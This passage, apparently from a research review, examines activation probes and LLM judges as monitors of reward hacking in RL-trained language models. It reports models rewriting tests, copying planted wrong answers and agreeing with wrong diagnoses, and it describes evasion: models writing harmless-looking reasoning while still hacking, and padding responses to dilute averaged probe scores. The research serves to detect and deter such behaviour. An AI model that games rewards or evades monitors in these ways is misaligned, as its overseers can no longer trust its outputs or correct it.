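The first term makes the summary keep whatever helps predict how the reasoning will continue, and the second reserves one number in the summary for hacking. The target zₜ₊₁ comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the method Representational Effective Theory (RET).

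A linear probe scores each token from that token's hidden state alone. That state partly reflects the earlier text, but the RET encoder can also use the earlier states directly. This should help when the decision to cheat comes long before the code that carries it out.

### Detection after 360 steps

The test set holds 553 responses from the updated model, of which 278 were labelled as hacks using fixed rules that check the final answer for the three exploits. The frozen monitor reached an AUC of 0.995 on individual tokens and 0.997 on whole responses ranked by their twentieth-highest token score. Under the rule described earlier, which flags a response if at least 20 tokens score above 0.7, the monitor flagged all 278 hacks and 14 of the 275 other responses, a false-alarm rate of 5.1%.

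To see how much each gap mattered, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained four versions of the monitor. The training text was either synthetic or the updated model's own, and the hidden states came from either the original or the updated model. All four versions flagged every hack and raised similar numbers of false alarms, so neither gap made much difference here. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that their concept directions barely turned during training. However, the test covered only one update with one random seed, and the update was fairly gentle because it trained a small adapter and penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour.

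The token AUC overstates the probe's accuracy because it leaves out the hardest tokens. The researchers excluded passages that an LLM judge marked as only considering an exploit, along with every passage it marked in a non-hacking response. They also chose the cut-off of 0.7 after looking at the updated model's outputs, so the count of 14 false alarms doesn't show how well a cut-off fixed in advance would have worked. The people who designed the instructions for the synthetic texts had also read some of those outputs.

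A bigger limitation is that the synthetic texts show the same three exploits that the updated model later used. The prompt also describes all three, and the model's reasoning often mentions the one it is about to use. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can prepare a probe for a known loophole, but the developer could also repair the scoring program to close it. A prepared probe would be more valuable against exploits that nobody has listed.

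RET did better than the linear and difference-of-means probes on both tokens and whole responses. The comparison on whole responses is somewhat uneven, because the researchers drew on the real outputs when setting RET's cut-off but set the simpler probes' cut-offs to match RET's rate of false token alarms on the synthetic text. RET's advantage on tokens is more secure, since it also led when the researchers compared the monitors across a range of cut-offs. The advantage may not matter much in practice, because a linear probe worked about as well as RET when the researchers used each to guide training.

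### Were the 14 false alarms really false?

Ten of the 14 falsely flagged responses contain reasoning about exploits that the LLM judge had marked. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe each of the 14, and the descriptions fall into four groups:

| What the response contains | Responses |
|---|---|
| Exploit-like code in the final answer, which the labelling rules missed | 2 |
| A decision to use an exploit, cut off before any final answer | 1 |
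| A proposal to use an exploit that the final answer does not carry out | 8 |
| A fixed or placeholder answer, which the reasoning calls a "hack" | 3 |

The first two look like labelling errors. One answer includes a patch to the test report and the other calls a function that exits the program, though it is unclear whether either would have worked. The third would probably have become a hack if the response had run a few hundred tokens longer. The researchers had already removed 24 similar unfinished responses from their collection, so the count could easily have been higher.

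The group of eight is harder to judge. In one of these responses, the model proposes exiting the program early, notes that the instructions forbid it, and then writes an ordinary solution. A researcher looking for early signs of hacking would want the monitor to flag this, but someone using the monitor to set rewards would not want to penalise it, since the model followed its instructions. The synthetic texts with rejected exploits were meant to teach the monitor to distinguish considering an exploit from using one, but they failed to in these cases.

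Anyone who builds a probe in advance must decide what an alarm should mean, and this decision affects both the probe and its reported error rate. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, under prompts that permit shortcuts. Each attempt has two labels. The first records whether the final files contain a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded output. The second also requires that the shortcut worked, meaning that the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

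The two labels often differ. On the test problems where the model could edit the tests, 2,478 attempts contained a shortcut but only 333 of these succeeded, so the second label marks most shortcuts as negatives. The probes that Jiang and colleagues trained on this label recognised successful exploits well, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99, but their AUCs for separating all shortcuts from honest work were between 0.13 and 0.65. Most were below 0.5, which means those probes tended to score honest work higher than shortcuts. Probes trained on the first label reached 0.96 to 0.998 on the same comparison.

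In that data, 80% of successful exploits were on three problems, so the exact figures for success are uncertain. The effect was also much smaller when the model could not edit the tests. But the advice to label attempts as well as successes suits reinforcement learning, where a model may try a hack many times before the hack first earns a reward. In the runs by Wu and Tang, a probe trained only on successes could have classified the failed test rewrites of the first ten steps as honest work.

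### Knowing the concept but not the exploit

The out-of-domain probes of Wong and colleagues are a harder test than RET's because their training data is unrelated to the environment and shares only a general concept with the hack. For coding, the data covers lying, flattery and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). For medical chat, it consists of responses from models instructed by system prompt to be sycophantic. For biographies, it consists of texts with the invented facts already labelled.

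All the figures below come from labelled responses in the target environment. The in-domain probes appeared earlier and are here for comparison.

| Task | Concept in the out-of-domain data | In-domain AUC | Out-of-domain AUC | Out-of-domain recall | Out-of-domain false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Deception | 0.98 | 0.84 | 51% | 10% |
| Medical chat | Sycophancy | 0.91 | 0.65 | 18% | 10% |
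| Biography | Hallucination | 0.92 | 0.68 | 62% | 27% |

The in-domain results show that the hidden states contain enough information to identify most hacks in all three tasks. The out-of-domain probes either use the wrong part of the hidden states or detect a slightly different property. Lowering the medical probe's threshold raises its recall to 75%, but the probe then also flags 48% of the responses that aren't hacks.

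The sycophancy probe does worst even though the hack in medical chat is a form of sycophancy, probably because of how the task defines a hack. Half of the leading questions in training suggest a correct diagnosis, and agreeing with it counts as correct. Agreement is a hack only when the suggested diagnosis is wrong. A probe that detects agreement or a flattering tone would respond in both cases, and telling them apart requires medical knowledge.

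The biography task has a similar problem. A biography counts as a hack if it contains at least 11 checkable claims and the start of the subject's Wikipedia article supports fewer than 20% of them. Before any training, on average only 23% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. Ordinary biographies are therefore also full of apparent inventions, which a hallucination probe could reasonably flag. The hacks differ mainly in that they contain more claims.

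In both cases the probe may be detecting its own concept quite well. "Sycophancy" and "hallucination" are reasonable names for these hacks, but the labels are based on different criteria. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction, which had an AUC of 0.97, avoided this mismatch because the coding task's labels are based on something very close to gaming a metric.

Even the figures in the table can overstate how well a probe will detect hacks in a live run. With a threshold chosen to catch more hacks, the biography probe had a recall of 68% on the labelled test set, but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged as models learnt to hack during training. Those runs acted on the probe's flags, so part of the drop may come from the model learning to avoid the probe.

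### Thresholds that move

A probe's threshold can become useless in a new environment even if its AUC holds up. The deception probe for coding is the clearest example. Wong and colleagues chose thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the deception data, but on code the same thresholds gave 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. The error grows as the threshold falls because this probe gives middling scores to ordinary code far more often than to ordinary conversation. On code, 30% of non-hacking responses score between the two looser thresholds, 0.48 and 0.29, compared with 5% of honest responses in the deception data.

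No single correction would fix all three thresholds. Doubling every intended rate, for example, would work for the middle one but not the other two. Someone who knew only the result for the strictest threshold might conclude that the calibration had carried over and lower the threshold to catch more hacks.

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on the new run itself, using the false-alarm rate over the first 15 to 20 steps. If the model hardly ever hacks at that stage, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so a researcher can get a false-alarm rate of about 5%, say, by choosing the threshold that flags 5% of responses, with no labelling. This would work for Qwen3-4B on the coding task, but not for Wu and Tang's two models, which try to rewrite the tests from the first step, or for medical chat, where the untrained model already gives in to some wrong suggestions. The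 method also can't measure recall, because the early steps it relies on contain few or no hacks.

### Longer responses

Wong and colleagues abandoned two kinds of simpler probe, those that averaged the hidden states over the response and those that read only the last token, because models easily evaded both as their responses grew longer.

The trouble with averaging is dilution. Suppose a hack consists of a test function of 30 tokens, each with a concept score of 6, and all other tokens score 0. Suppose also that the attention-pooled probe from earlier gives q · h = 3 for the 30 tokens and 0 for the rest. The response then gets these scores:

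| Length of response | Mean pooling | Attention pooling | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.8 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 600 tokens | 0.3 | 3.1 | 6 |

With a threshold of 1, mean pooling detects the hack in the short response but misses the identical hack in the long one. The model doesn't have to disguise the hack, because 500 tokens of harmless comments are enough to bring the score below the threshold. Attention pooling's score also falls as harmless text is added, but much more slowly. A last-token probe doesn't average, but it depends on how much of the earlier hack is still represented at the end of the response, which may be little if the response ends with a paragraph of explanation.

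Rules that look for a few high-scoring tokens have the opposite weakness, because a longer honest response has more chances to produce them. On the synthetic text, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that 0.26% of non-hacking tokens scored above RET's cut-off of 0.7. At that rate, an honest response of 1,000 tokens would contain two or three such tokens on average, below the 20 needed for an alarm. An honest response of 8,000 tokens, close to their set-up's limit, would contain about 21. These estimates are rough because real errors cluster in particular passages, but a fixed count clearly makes false alarms more likely in longer responses.

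The choice of pooling can also determine how well a probe transfers to another environment, even when the methods score almost the same in the original one. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on their own data. The best was a version of MultiMax that averages the eight highest token scores, with an AUC of 0.987, followed by attention pooling at 0.982. When they applied both, unchanged, to a different coding environment that contained a trap for cheaters, attention pooling reached 0.917 and MultiMax only 0.634. Perhaps MultiMax relied on a few tokens typical of shortcuts in the first environment, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

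### New kinds of hack

A probe can also be trained on some hacks and tested on others, a case between training on the exact exploit and training only on a broad concept. Jiang and colleagues tested this by leaving whole families of shortcuts out of the training data. When the omitted family involved cheating inside the solution, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, the probes still detected it with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to between 0.76 and 0.82 when the omitted family was tampering with the tests.

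A probe trained on one way of cheating in a solution file recognises others, but is noticeably worse at recognising a hack in a different file. This is discouraging for the LeetCode task, where the hack that models discover is rewriting the tests. If the figures carry over, a probe trained on hard-coded outputs would do about as well there as the general deception probe did.

The same study's results were more encouraging for hacks that researchers prompt a model to produce. Qwen3-8B seldom takes shortcuts unprompted. Under a neutral prompt that did not let it edit the tests, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained one. Jiang and colleagues therefore told the model that only passing the visible tests counted, and in one version that it could do so by any means necessary. Probes trained on these attempts still had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00 when tested on attempts made without the permissive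 wording, which suggests they had not simply learned to recognise when the model had permission to cheat. Prompting a model to cheat is thus a plausible way to get training data before a run. It also produces text in the model's own style, which text written by another model may not match.

### Probes that go stale

All of this assumes that a probe still works after the model's weights change. The RET monitor did after one training run. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on a much wider range of updates, though not for reward hacking. Duan trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties of a prompt: harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, and whether a request deserves a refusal. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways, and measured the AUC again on the same test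 prompts. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

Some of the updates were quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with small adapters, on general instructions, on refusals or on removing personal information from text. The two kinds had very different effects:

| Update | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
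|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it evidently leaves most of the hidden states unchanged too. Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning with an adapter, as used by Wong and colleagues and by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, is meant to preserve behaviour.

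The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. These figures cover all twelve updates:

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
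| Refusal | 0.99 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probe lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but at a strict threshold it misses 12 percentage points more of its targets than before. A stable AUC is therefore not enough to show that a probe will still work in a monitor that needs a low false-alarm rate.

A run that rewards hacking retrains the same behaviour that a hacking probe monitors. Duan's evidence is mixed on whether this degrades a probe more than training on other behaviours does. Training on the removal of personal information degraded the personal-information probe most, but training on refusals left the refusal probe almost unchanged.

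Most of the probes read the last token of the prompt, but a probe for reward hacking has to read the response. In a small check with 12 comparisons, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts, so the main results may understate the problem for reward hacking. However, none of the updates was a reinforcement learning run, and the two direct tests on models trained to hack, RET and the concept directions of Wu and Tang, found little change. Duan's updates also did not reward the model for a lower probe score, as a penalty on that score would.

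When a probe became less accurate after the model was updated, the model's hidden states usually still contained the relevant information, but the probe's direction no longer matched it. New probes trained on the updated model's hidden states recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

This suggests a repair that needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the original and the updated model, which gave pairs of hidden states h and h′, and fitted a map A so that A·h′ came as close as possible to h. The old probe then scored A·h′ instead of h′. In a trial with 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results were often much better. The personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853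 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made performance worse, so the gain came from matching the two models' states.

A team could do the same during reinforcement learning by running a fixed set of texts through the original model and each saved checkpoint. Duan fitted a separate map for every update and layer, so a long run would need new maps as the weights change. The team would have to measure how often.

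## What does a probe catch that reading the output does not?

Preparing a probe, setting its threshold and refitting it as the weights change takes a lot of work, which is only worthwhile if the probe finds hacks that a simpler check would miss. The simplest check is a rule, such as a search for the text "def run_tests". On the LeetCode task this rule finds every hack, because a response only counts as a hack if it defines that function. But someone has to know the exploit before they can write the rule. An LLM judge can work from a general description of cheating.

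A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, whereas an LLM monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double that cost, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research. That estimate is for misuse filters, but the same reasoning applies to training. A probe also returns a score at every token, so it could flag a rollout before the model finishes it. The most ambitious claim for probes is that they can detect an intention to cheat before the model acts on it, even if the model never writes it down.

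There is little evidence that a probe catches anything that reading the output does not. Eight of the 14 false alarms from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor were responses that proposed an exploit and then didn't use it. A check of the final code would miss those proposals, but the model had written them in its reasoning, where a judge could also read them. In the runs by Beigi and colleagues, the ability to explain an exploit appeared in the hidden states only seven training steps before it appeared in the model's answers. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* leaves it to future work to establish whether access to hidden states has any advantage besides efficiency.

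A probe reads a hidden state, which represents the text so far, so it may be using the same evidence as a judge that reads the text itself. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026) removed the textual evidence of a behaviour and scored the probes again. Across three set-ups, including sandbagging and sycophancy, the AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.30. A probe that started at 0.95 would fall to between 0.65 and 0.85, keeping some signal but losing much of its value as a monitor.

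### An experiment where a simple comparison was enough

In 2026 a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems such as 30 − 12 + 5. The researcher deliberately put a bug in the reward program so that it accepted both the correct answer, 23, and 47, the result of treating every minus as a plus.

At first the model never gave the second kind of answer, so training had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then put the wrong number in the prompt, presented as the answer from "a previous attempt", added a worked example that copied such a number, and lengthened the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps the model was copying the number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

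The researcher next trained logistic probes to tell hacked responses from honest ones and tested them on new prompts, alongside some simpler detectors:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average hidden state of the response | AUC 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the response | AUC 0.996 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | AUC 0.565 |
| Size of the answer | AUC 0.98 |
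| Probability that the model gave its own output | AUC 0.91 |
| Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt | 100% correct |

A hacked response was only a few tokens long, so its first few tokens already included the copied answer, and the second row therefore doesn't show early warning. Before the response began, the probe did little better than guessing. In the fourth row, treating every minus as a plus makes the answer larger, so a probe could do nearly as well just by detecting large numbers.

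### What would have had to differ

The researcher had planted the bug and so knew what to compare. The probe had also learned from labelled examples of the exploit. When nobody knows the exploit, neither the comparison nor the labelled examples are available. A better test would apply a probe built from other material, such as Wu and Tang's sentence pairs, to a loophole its builders had not seen, and compare it with a judge that had not been given information about the loophole either.

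Responses would also have to be longer for a monitor to intervene before the model cheats. When a model copies a number straight away, there is no time to do so. In long responses like those of Wilhelm and colleagues' Llama model, where the signs of hacking were strongest near the start, a monitor could step in early.

A probe would also help if the hack looked like honest work. The researcher tried to produce such a hack by requiring at least four lines of working, which the reward program did not check. The model could have written some plausible steps and then copied the wrong number, but it never learnt to. The hacking rate reached 6% once and then fell, while true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Faked working was too rare in the model's responses for GRPO to reinforce, and honest working earned the same reward.

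The researcher concluded that when answers are checkable, a hack tends to be either obvious in the output or too rare for the model to learn. This is plausible for sums, but the experiment used one small model and one random seed, and the model could already do most of the sums. Wu and Tang's models returned to hacking when honest solutions were scarce, so disguised hacks may be more likely on problems the model can't solve. Even a well-disguised wrong sum would fail a comparison with the right answer, so a probe is more useful on tasks where no such answer is available.

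### Probes and LLM judges on the same coding task

Wong and colleagues tested four LLM judges on the same held-out coding responses they used for their in-domain probe. They gave each judge the problem, the response and a general description of how the evaluation works. The instructions listed ways of manipulating an evaluation but didn't mention replacing run_tests(), and included a warning not to trust the response's own comments and explanations. Each judge returned a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each judge, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

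| Monitor | Flags a response at | AUC | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain probe | its own threshold | 0.983 | 92% | about 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 or more | 0.909 | 87% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 0.884 | 84% | 11.1% |
| Out-of-domain probe (deception) | 0.48 | 0.84 | 51% | 9.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 or more | 0.838 | 67% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 or more | 0.820 | 67% | 3.5% |

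The in-domain probe's false-alarm rate is calculated from its recall and the share of its flags that were hacks. The out-of-domain probe's figures come from 1,119 responses and the others from 1,577, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

Judges given the same instructions used the scale very differently. Kimi gave about 95% of the non-hacks a score of 0, so any higher score was suspicious. DeepSeek gave 11% of them the maximum score of 10, so no threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 5%.

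The deception probe has a slightly higher AUC than Qwen3 235B, yet it catches fewer hacks and raises more false alarms. The reason is that the AUC covers all thresholds. For a monitor that only answers yes or no, with recall R and false-alarm rate F, a random hack gets a yes and a random non-hack a no with probability R(1 − F). Counting ties as half, this works out as

AUC = (1 + R − F) / 2

For Qwen3 235B the formula gives (1 + 0.673 − 0.035) / 2 = 0.819, almost exactly the 0.820 in the table. For Kimi it gives 0.912, against 0.909. Both judges' scores are in effect binary, so lowering their thresholds would be little better than flagging extra responses at random. For the deception probe at its threshold, the same formula gives only 0.71, well below its AUC of 0.84, so its scores at other thresholds also help separate hacks from non-hacks. A researcher can therefore trade false alarms for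 recall with the probe, which is hardly possible with these two judges. At 88% recall, however, the probe flags 40% of the non-hacks, while Kimi flags under 5% at 87% recall.

The in-domain probe beats every judge, but unlike the judges, it was trained on labelled examples of this hack. The deception probe, which also had no such examples, is the fairer comparison, and it does worse than the best judge. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the in-domain probe does better because of the hidden states or because of the labels. A text classifier trained on the same labelled responses would help to separate the two explanations.

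### Hacks that a reader can't recognise

The gap between the in-domain probe and the judge was much larger on the tasks without code. In medical chat, the judge, Qwen3 235B, had an AUC of 0.69 and caught 14% of the hacks. On biographies, it had an AUC of 0.66, caught 29% of the hacks and flagged 25% of the other texts. Letting it reason before answering lowered the AUC slightly on both tasks. The in-domain probes kept AUCs above 0.9, while the out-of-domain probes did about as badly as the judge.

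A judge can't detect the medical hack unless it can determine which diagnosis is right. When Wong and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3 235B, to label the medical responses, they also gave it a physician's answer for comparison. People who checked 50 of these comparisons agreed with the model's verdict 96% of the time. The judge's poor result is therefore more likely due to the missing reference answer than to an inability to read medical text. Where a developer can obtain reference answers, giving them to the judge may help more than adding a probe.

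It is less clear how the in-domain medical probe works without a reference answer. The model may represent the patient's suggestion as wrong while agreeing with it, and the probe may have found that representation. If so, the probe would be catching something that isn't in the text. But models that had learnt the hack also wrote phrases like "You're absolutely right" more often, so the probe could instead have learnt to recognise their style. A useful test would compare the probe's scores when the same trained model agrees with right and wrong suggestions in equally warm language.

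### What each monitor costs

The probe that Wong and colleagues used passes each hidden state through 100 units, which takes a few hundred thousand parameters. Their judges use between 13 and 40 billion parameters for each token, so they do tens of thousands of times as much arithmetic as the probe.

That ratio leaves out the separate pass through the four-billion-parameter model that records the hidden states. Going by parameter counts, this pass takes between a tenth and a third as much compute as a judge's reading. A training system that records the states during generation would not need this pass.

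A full coding run produces 102,400 rollouts, and a judge has to read every one. Each run took 8 to 12 hours on a single H200, a high-end graphics processor, and most of the variation came from waiting for the judges' replies. Those replies were limited to 16 tokens. With reasoning, the limit rose to 1,024 tokens for Qwen3 235B and 2,048 for GLM 5.1, so judging every rollout takes much more computation.

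A cheaper arrangement sends the judge only the responses that the probe flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes combinations of probes and LLM classifiers that cut both costs and errors in misuse detection. For reward hacking, suppose that 1% of rollouts are hacks and that the deception probe, at its loosest threshold, is used to select rollouts for Kimi to judge. The probe flags about 40% of rollouts, so Kimi judges 60% fewer. If the two monitors' errors are independent, together they catch 77% of hacks and falsely flag about 2% of the other rollouts. Their errors probably overlap, since both monitors depend on the same text, and overlap would raise both recall and the false-alarm rate.

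### When the text becomes less informative

A monitor that reads text can also lose accuracy when training rewards the model for passing it. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports this in open models trained on a combined reward for completing the task and passing a monitor of their written reasoning. The models learnt to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to hack. Linear probes on the hidden states of the reasoning tokens still had high recall after the text monitor stopped working. The experiments used two coding environments designed to encourage cheating. One had basic programming problems that could be solved honestly, and in the other, Largest Island, hacking was the only way to earn the reward.

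Text may become less informative even without such pressure, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers monitors that read internal activity more urgent, in training as well as in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

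Laboratories have not settled on probes as a replacement for reading a model's output. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends trying simple methods first, including probing, prompting and reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic's production monitors build on a technique that translates a model's internal activity into text, whereas a probe scores one concept chosen in advance. Lindsey says the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

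## How accurate must a probe be before penalties make hacking unprofitable?

A monitor that penalises flagged rollouts need only catch enough hacks that hacking earns less, on average, than an honest attempt. The published rewards for the LeetCode task are enough to calculate the required catch rate.

### The break-even condition

Let R be the reward for passing the tests and P the penalty for a flagged rollout. Let p be the share of honest attempts that solve the problem, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Assume that hacks always pass, and that the monitor flags correct and incorrect honest attempts equally often. Both kinds of rollout also collect the small reward for code that compiles, F. The average rewards are then

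hacking: F + R − rP

honest work: F + pR − fP

F cancels in the comparison, and honest work pays more when

r − f > (1 − p) × R / P

This condition is calculated from the published reward values, but Wong and colleagues do not state it. The left side measures how much more often the monitor flags a hack than an honest attempt. The right side is the threshold that the left side must exceed, which is higher when problems are harder and lower when the penalty is larger.

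Wong and colleagues work through one case, which serves as a check. Their monitor is right 90% of the time, so r is 0.9 and f is 0.1. They use a solve rate of 35%, roughly the level when hacking breaks out. With R and P both at 3.0 and F at 0.5, a hack earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. Both results match their figures, although they describe the false alarms as falling only on correct attempts, which would put honest work at about 1.45. At this solve rate, r − f must exceed 0.65 for honest work to earn more, and the monitor's is 0.8. At the start of training, when the model solves only 20% of the problems, the threshold is 0.80 and the same monitor makes hacking and honest work equally profitable.

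*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also uses r − f, in a theory of how GRPO behaves when the program that checks answers makes random mistakes. In that theory, r − f only has to exceed zero, so any checker better than chance eventually pushes the model towards correct answers. The condition above gives the same threshold if p is 1 and honest work always succeeds. The threshold is higher in the coding task because a hack earns the full reward unless the monitor flags it, while honest work often earns nothing.

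### Measured monitors against the bar

The table applies the condition to each monitor, using the recall and false-alarm figures from the earlier sections. The last column shows the smallest penalty at which hacking would break even under each monitor, assuming a 35% solve rate.

| Monitor | r − f | Clears 0.65? | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, threshold 0.85 | 0.12 | no | 16.0 |
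| Deception probe, threshold 0.48 | 0.41 | no | 4.7 |
| Deception probe, threshold 0.29 | 0.48 | no | 4.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.63 | just misses | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.64 | just misses | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.73 | yes | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.82 | yes | 2.4 |
| In-domain probe | 0.87 | yes | 2.2 |

Several training results are consistent with this. With a penalty of 3.0, most runs ended in hacking when the monitor was the deception probe at its middle threshold or the Qwen3 235B judge. Penalties from low-recall monitors did not reduce hacking. The in-domain probe suppressed hacking, although those runs used somewhat easier problems, where the bar starts at about 0.62.

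The size of the penalty also had roughly the predicted effect. Wong and colleagues tried half and double the usual penalty. At half, r − f would have to exceed 1.3 to make hacking unprofitable, which is impossible because it can't exceed 1. Even with a perfect monitor, a hack would earn 2.0, against 1.55 for honest work. In the experiments, the model did learn to hack at this penalty, without having to evade the monitor. At double, the required r − f falls to about 0.33, which the deception probe exceeds at two of its three thresholds, and heavier penalties did suppress hacking more often. They also had side effects, including a collapse into useless answers in some runs.

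Jiang and colleagues used a much larger penalty, 10 times the monitor's score, against a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. When the penalty is proportional to the score, r and f become the average scores of hacks and of honest attempts. In their best run, 30.8% of attempts passed honestly, which would put the threshold at about 0.07, and only 1.5% of attempts cheated. This result is consistent with the condition but is a weak test of it, because a probe as accurate as theirs would probably have met a much higher threshold.

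Other results fit less well. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B have almost the same results in the table, but training with GLM as the judge led to less hacking and better code (19.4% of test problems solved, compared with 12.7% with Qwen). In one run with the deception probe at its loosest threshold, the model never started hacking, even though the probe fell well short of the accuracy needed to make hacking unprofitable.

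### Problems the model can't solve

A solve rate of 35% is an average over many problems, but GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem. With the penalty equal to the reward, the condition for a single problem becomes

p > 1 − (r − f)

With the 90% monitor, honest work therefore has a higher expected reward than hacking only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. The figure is 13% for the in-domain probe and 59% for the deception probe at its middle threshold. Qwen3-4B's solve rate on the hard set initially averages 20%, so hacking probably still has the higher expected reward on many problems with any of these monitors.

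*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, shows this happening. One of its three runs with a 90% monitor and a penalty of 3.0 ended in hacking. At around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks, which earned the full reward of 3.5. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of all rollouts and their average reward had settled near the expected 0.8. An average honest attempt earned more than that, but an ordinary wrong answer earned only 0.5, so training kept reinforcing the hack on problems the model couldn't solve.

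The suggested penalty of 4.0 would bring the average reward for a hack down to −0.10. The monitor also wrongly penalises a tenth of honest failures, which lowers their average reward from 0.5 to 0.2 with a penalty of 3.0 and to 0.1 with a penalty of 4.0. On an unsolvable problem, hacking and failing honestly earn the same average reward at a penalty of 3.75, so 4.0 would be just enough to make hacking unprofitable.

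### Monitors with random errors

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping a random share of the true labels. They used these to find out whether real monitors fail because they make too many errors or because of the kind they make.

For the monitors made by flipping labels at random, r − f is 0.8 at 90% accuracy, 0.4 at 70% and 0 at 50%, which is no better than chance. With a threshold of 0.65, the calculation predicts that only the 90% monitor will make hacking unprofitable. Hacking became rarer as accuracy rose, but the 70% monitor matched or beat the deception probe and the Qwen3 235B judge, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving coding ability. The deception probe (76% accurate) has almost the same r − f as the 70% monitor, and the judge (86% accurate) has a much higher one.

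"Matched or beat" is a modest standard, since most runs with those two monitors ended in hacking. The 2025 study departs more clearly from the prediction. Only one of its penalty runs had a final hacking rate above 20%, and that run used the 90% monitor just described. The 70% monitor didn't fail, although the prediction says it should have. Neither did a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which caught about 85–95% of hacks but was right only about half the time overall. If hacks were rare in those runs, its false-alarm rate must have been near 50% and its r − f around 0.4. With three runs per monitor, one failure at 90% and none at 70% could easily be chance. The runs were also only 200 steps long, half the length of the later ones, so some might have gone on to hack with more training.

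Part of the explanation may lie in group normalisation, which the break-even condition leaves out. False alarms spread out the rewards within a group, and the larger standard deviation shrinks every advantage, including the hack's. Suppose that one of 16 rollouts hacks a problem and the other 15 fail, and that the penalty is 3.0. Averaging over the monitor's possible verdicts, the hack gets these advantages:

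| Monitor | Recall | False alarms | r − f | Average advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | +3.9 |
| Random errors, 50% accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0 | +1.7 |
| Deception probe, threshold 0.48 | 51% | 10% | 0.41 | +1.5 |
| Random errors, 70% accuracy | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | +1.1 |
| Deception probe, threshold 0.29 | 88% | 40% | 0.48 | +1.0 |
| Random errors, 90% accuracy | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | +0.5 |

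All of these are positive. A caught hack earns 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, which is above the group's average whenever the monitor has wrongly flagged another rollout. At this penalty, only a perfect monitor would reduce the advantage to zero. But the push towards hacking is about a quarter weaker with the 70% monitor than with the deception probe at its middle threshold, even though their r − f is the same. Even the coin toss more than halves the push. A weaker push takes longer to establish a hack, and the model may learn to solve some of the problems in the meantime. But the noise also weakens the push towards correct solutions, so this is an inefficient way to hold off hacking.

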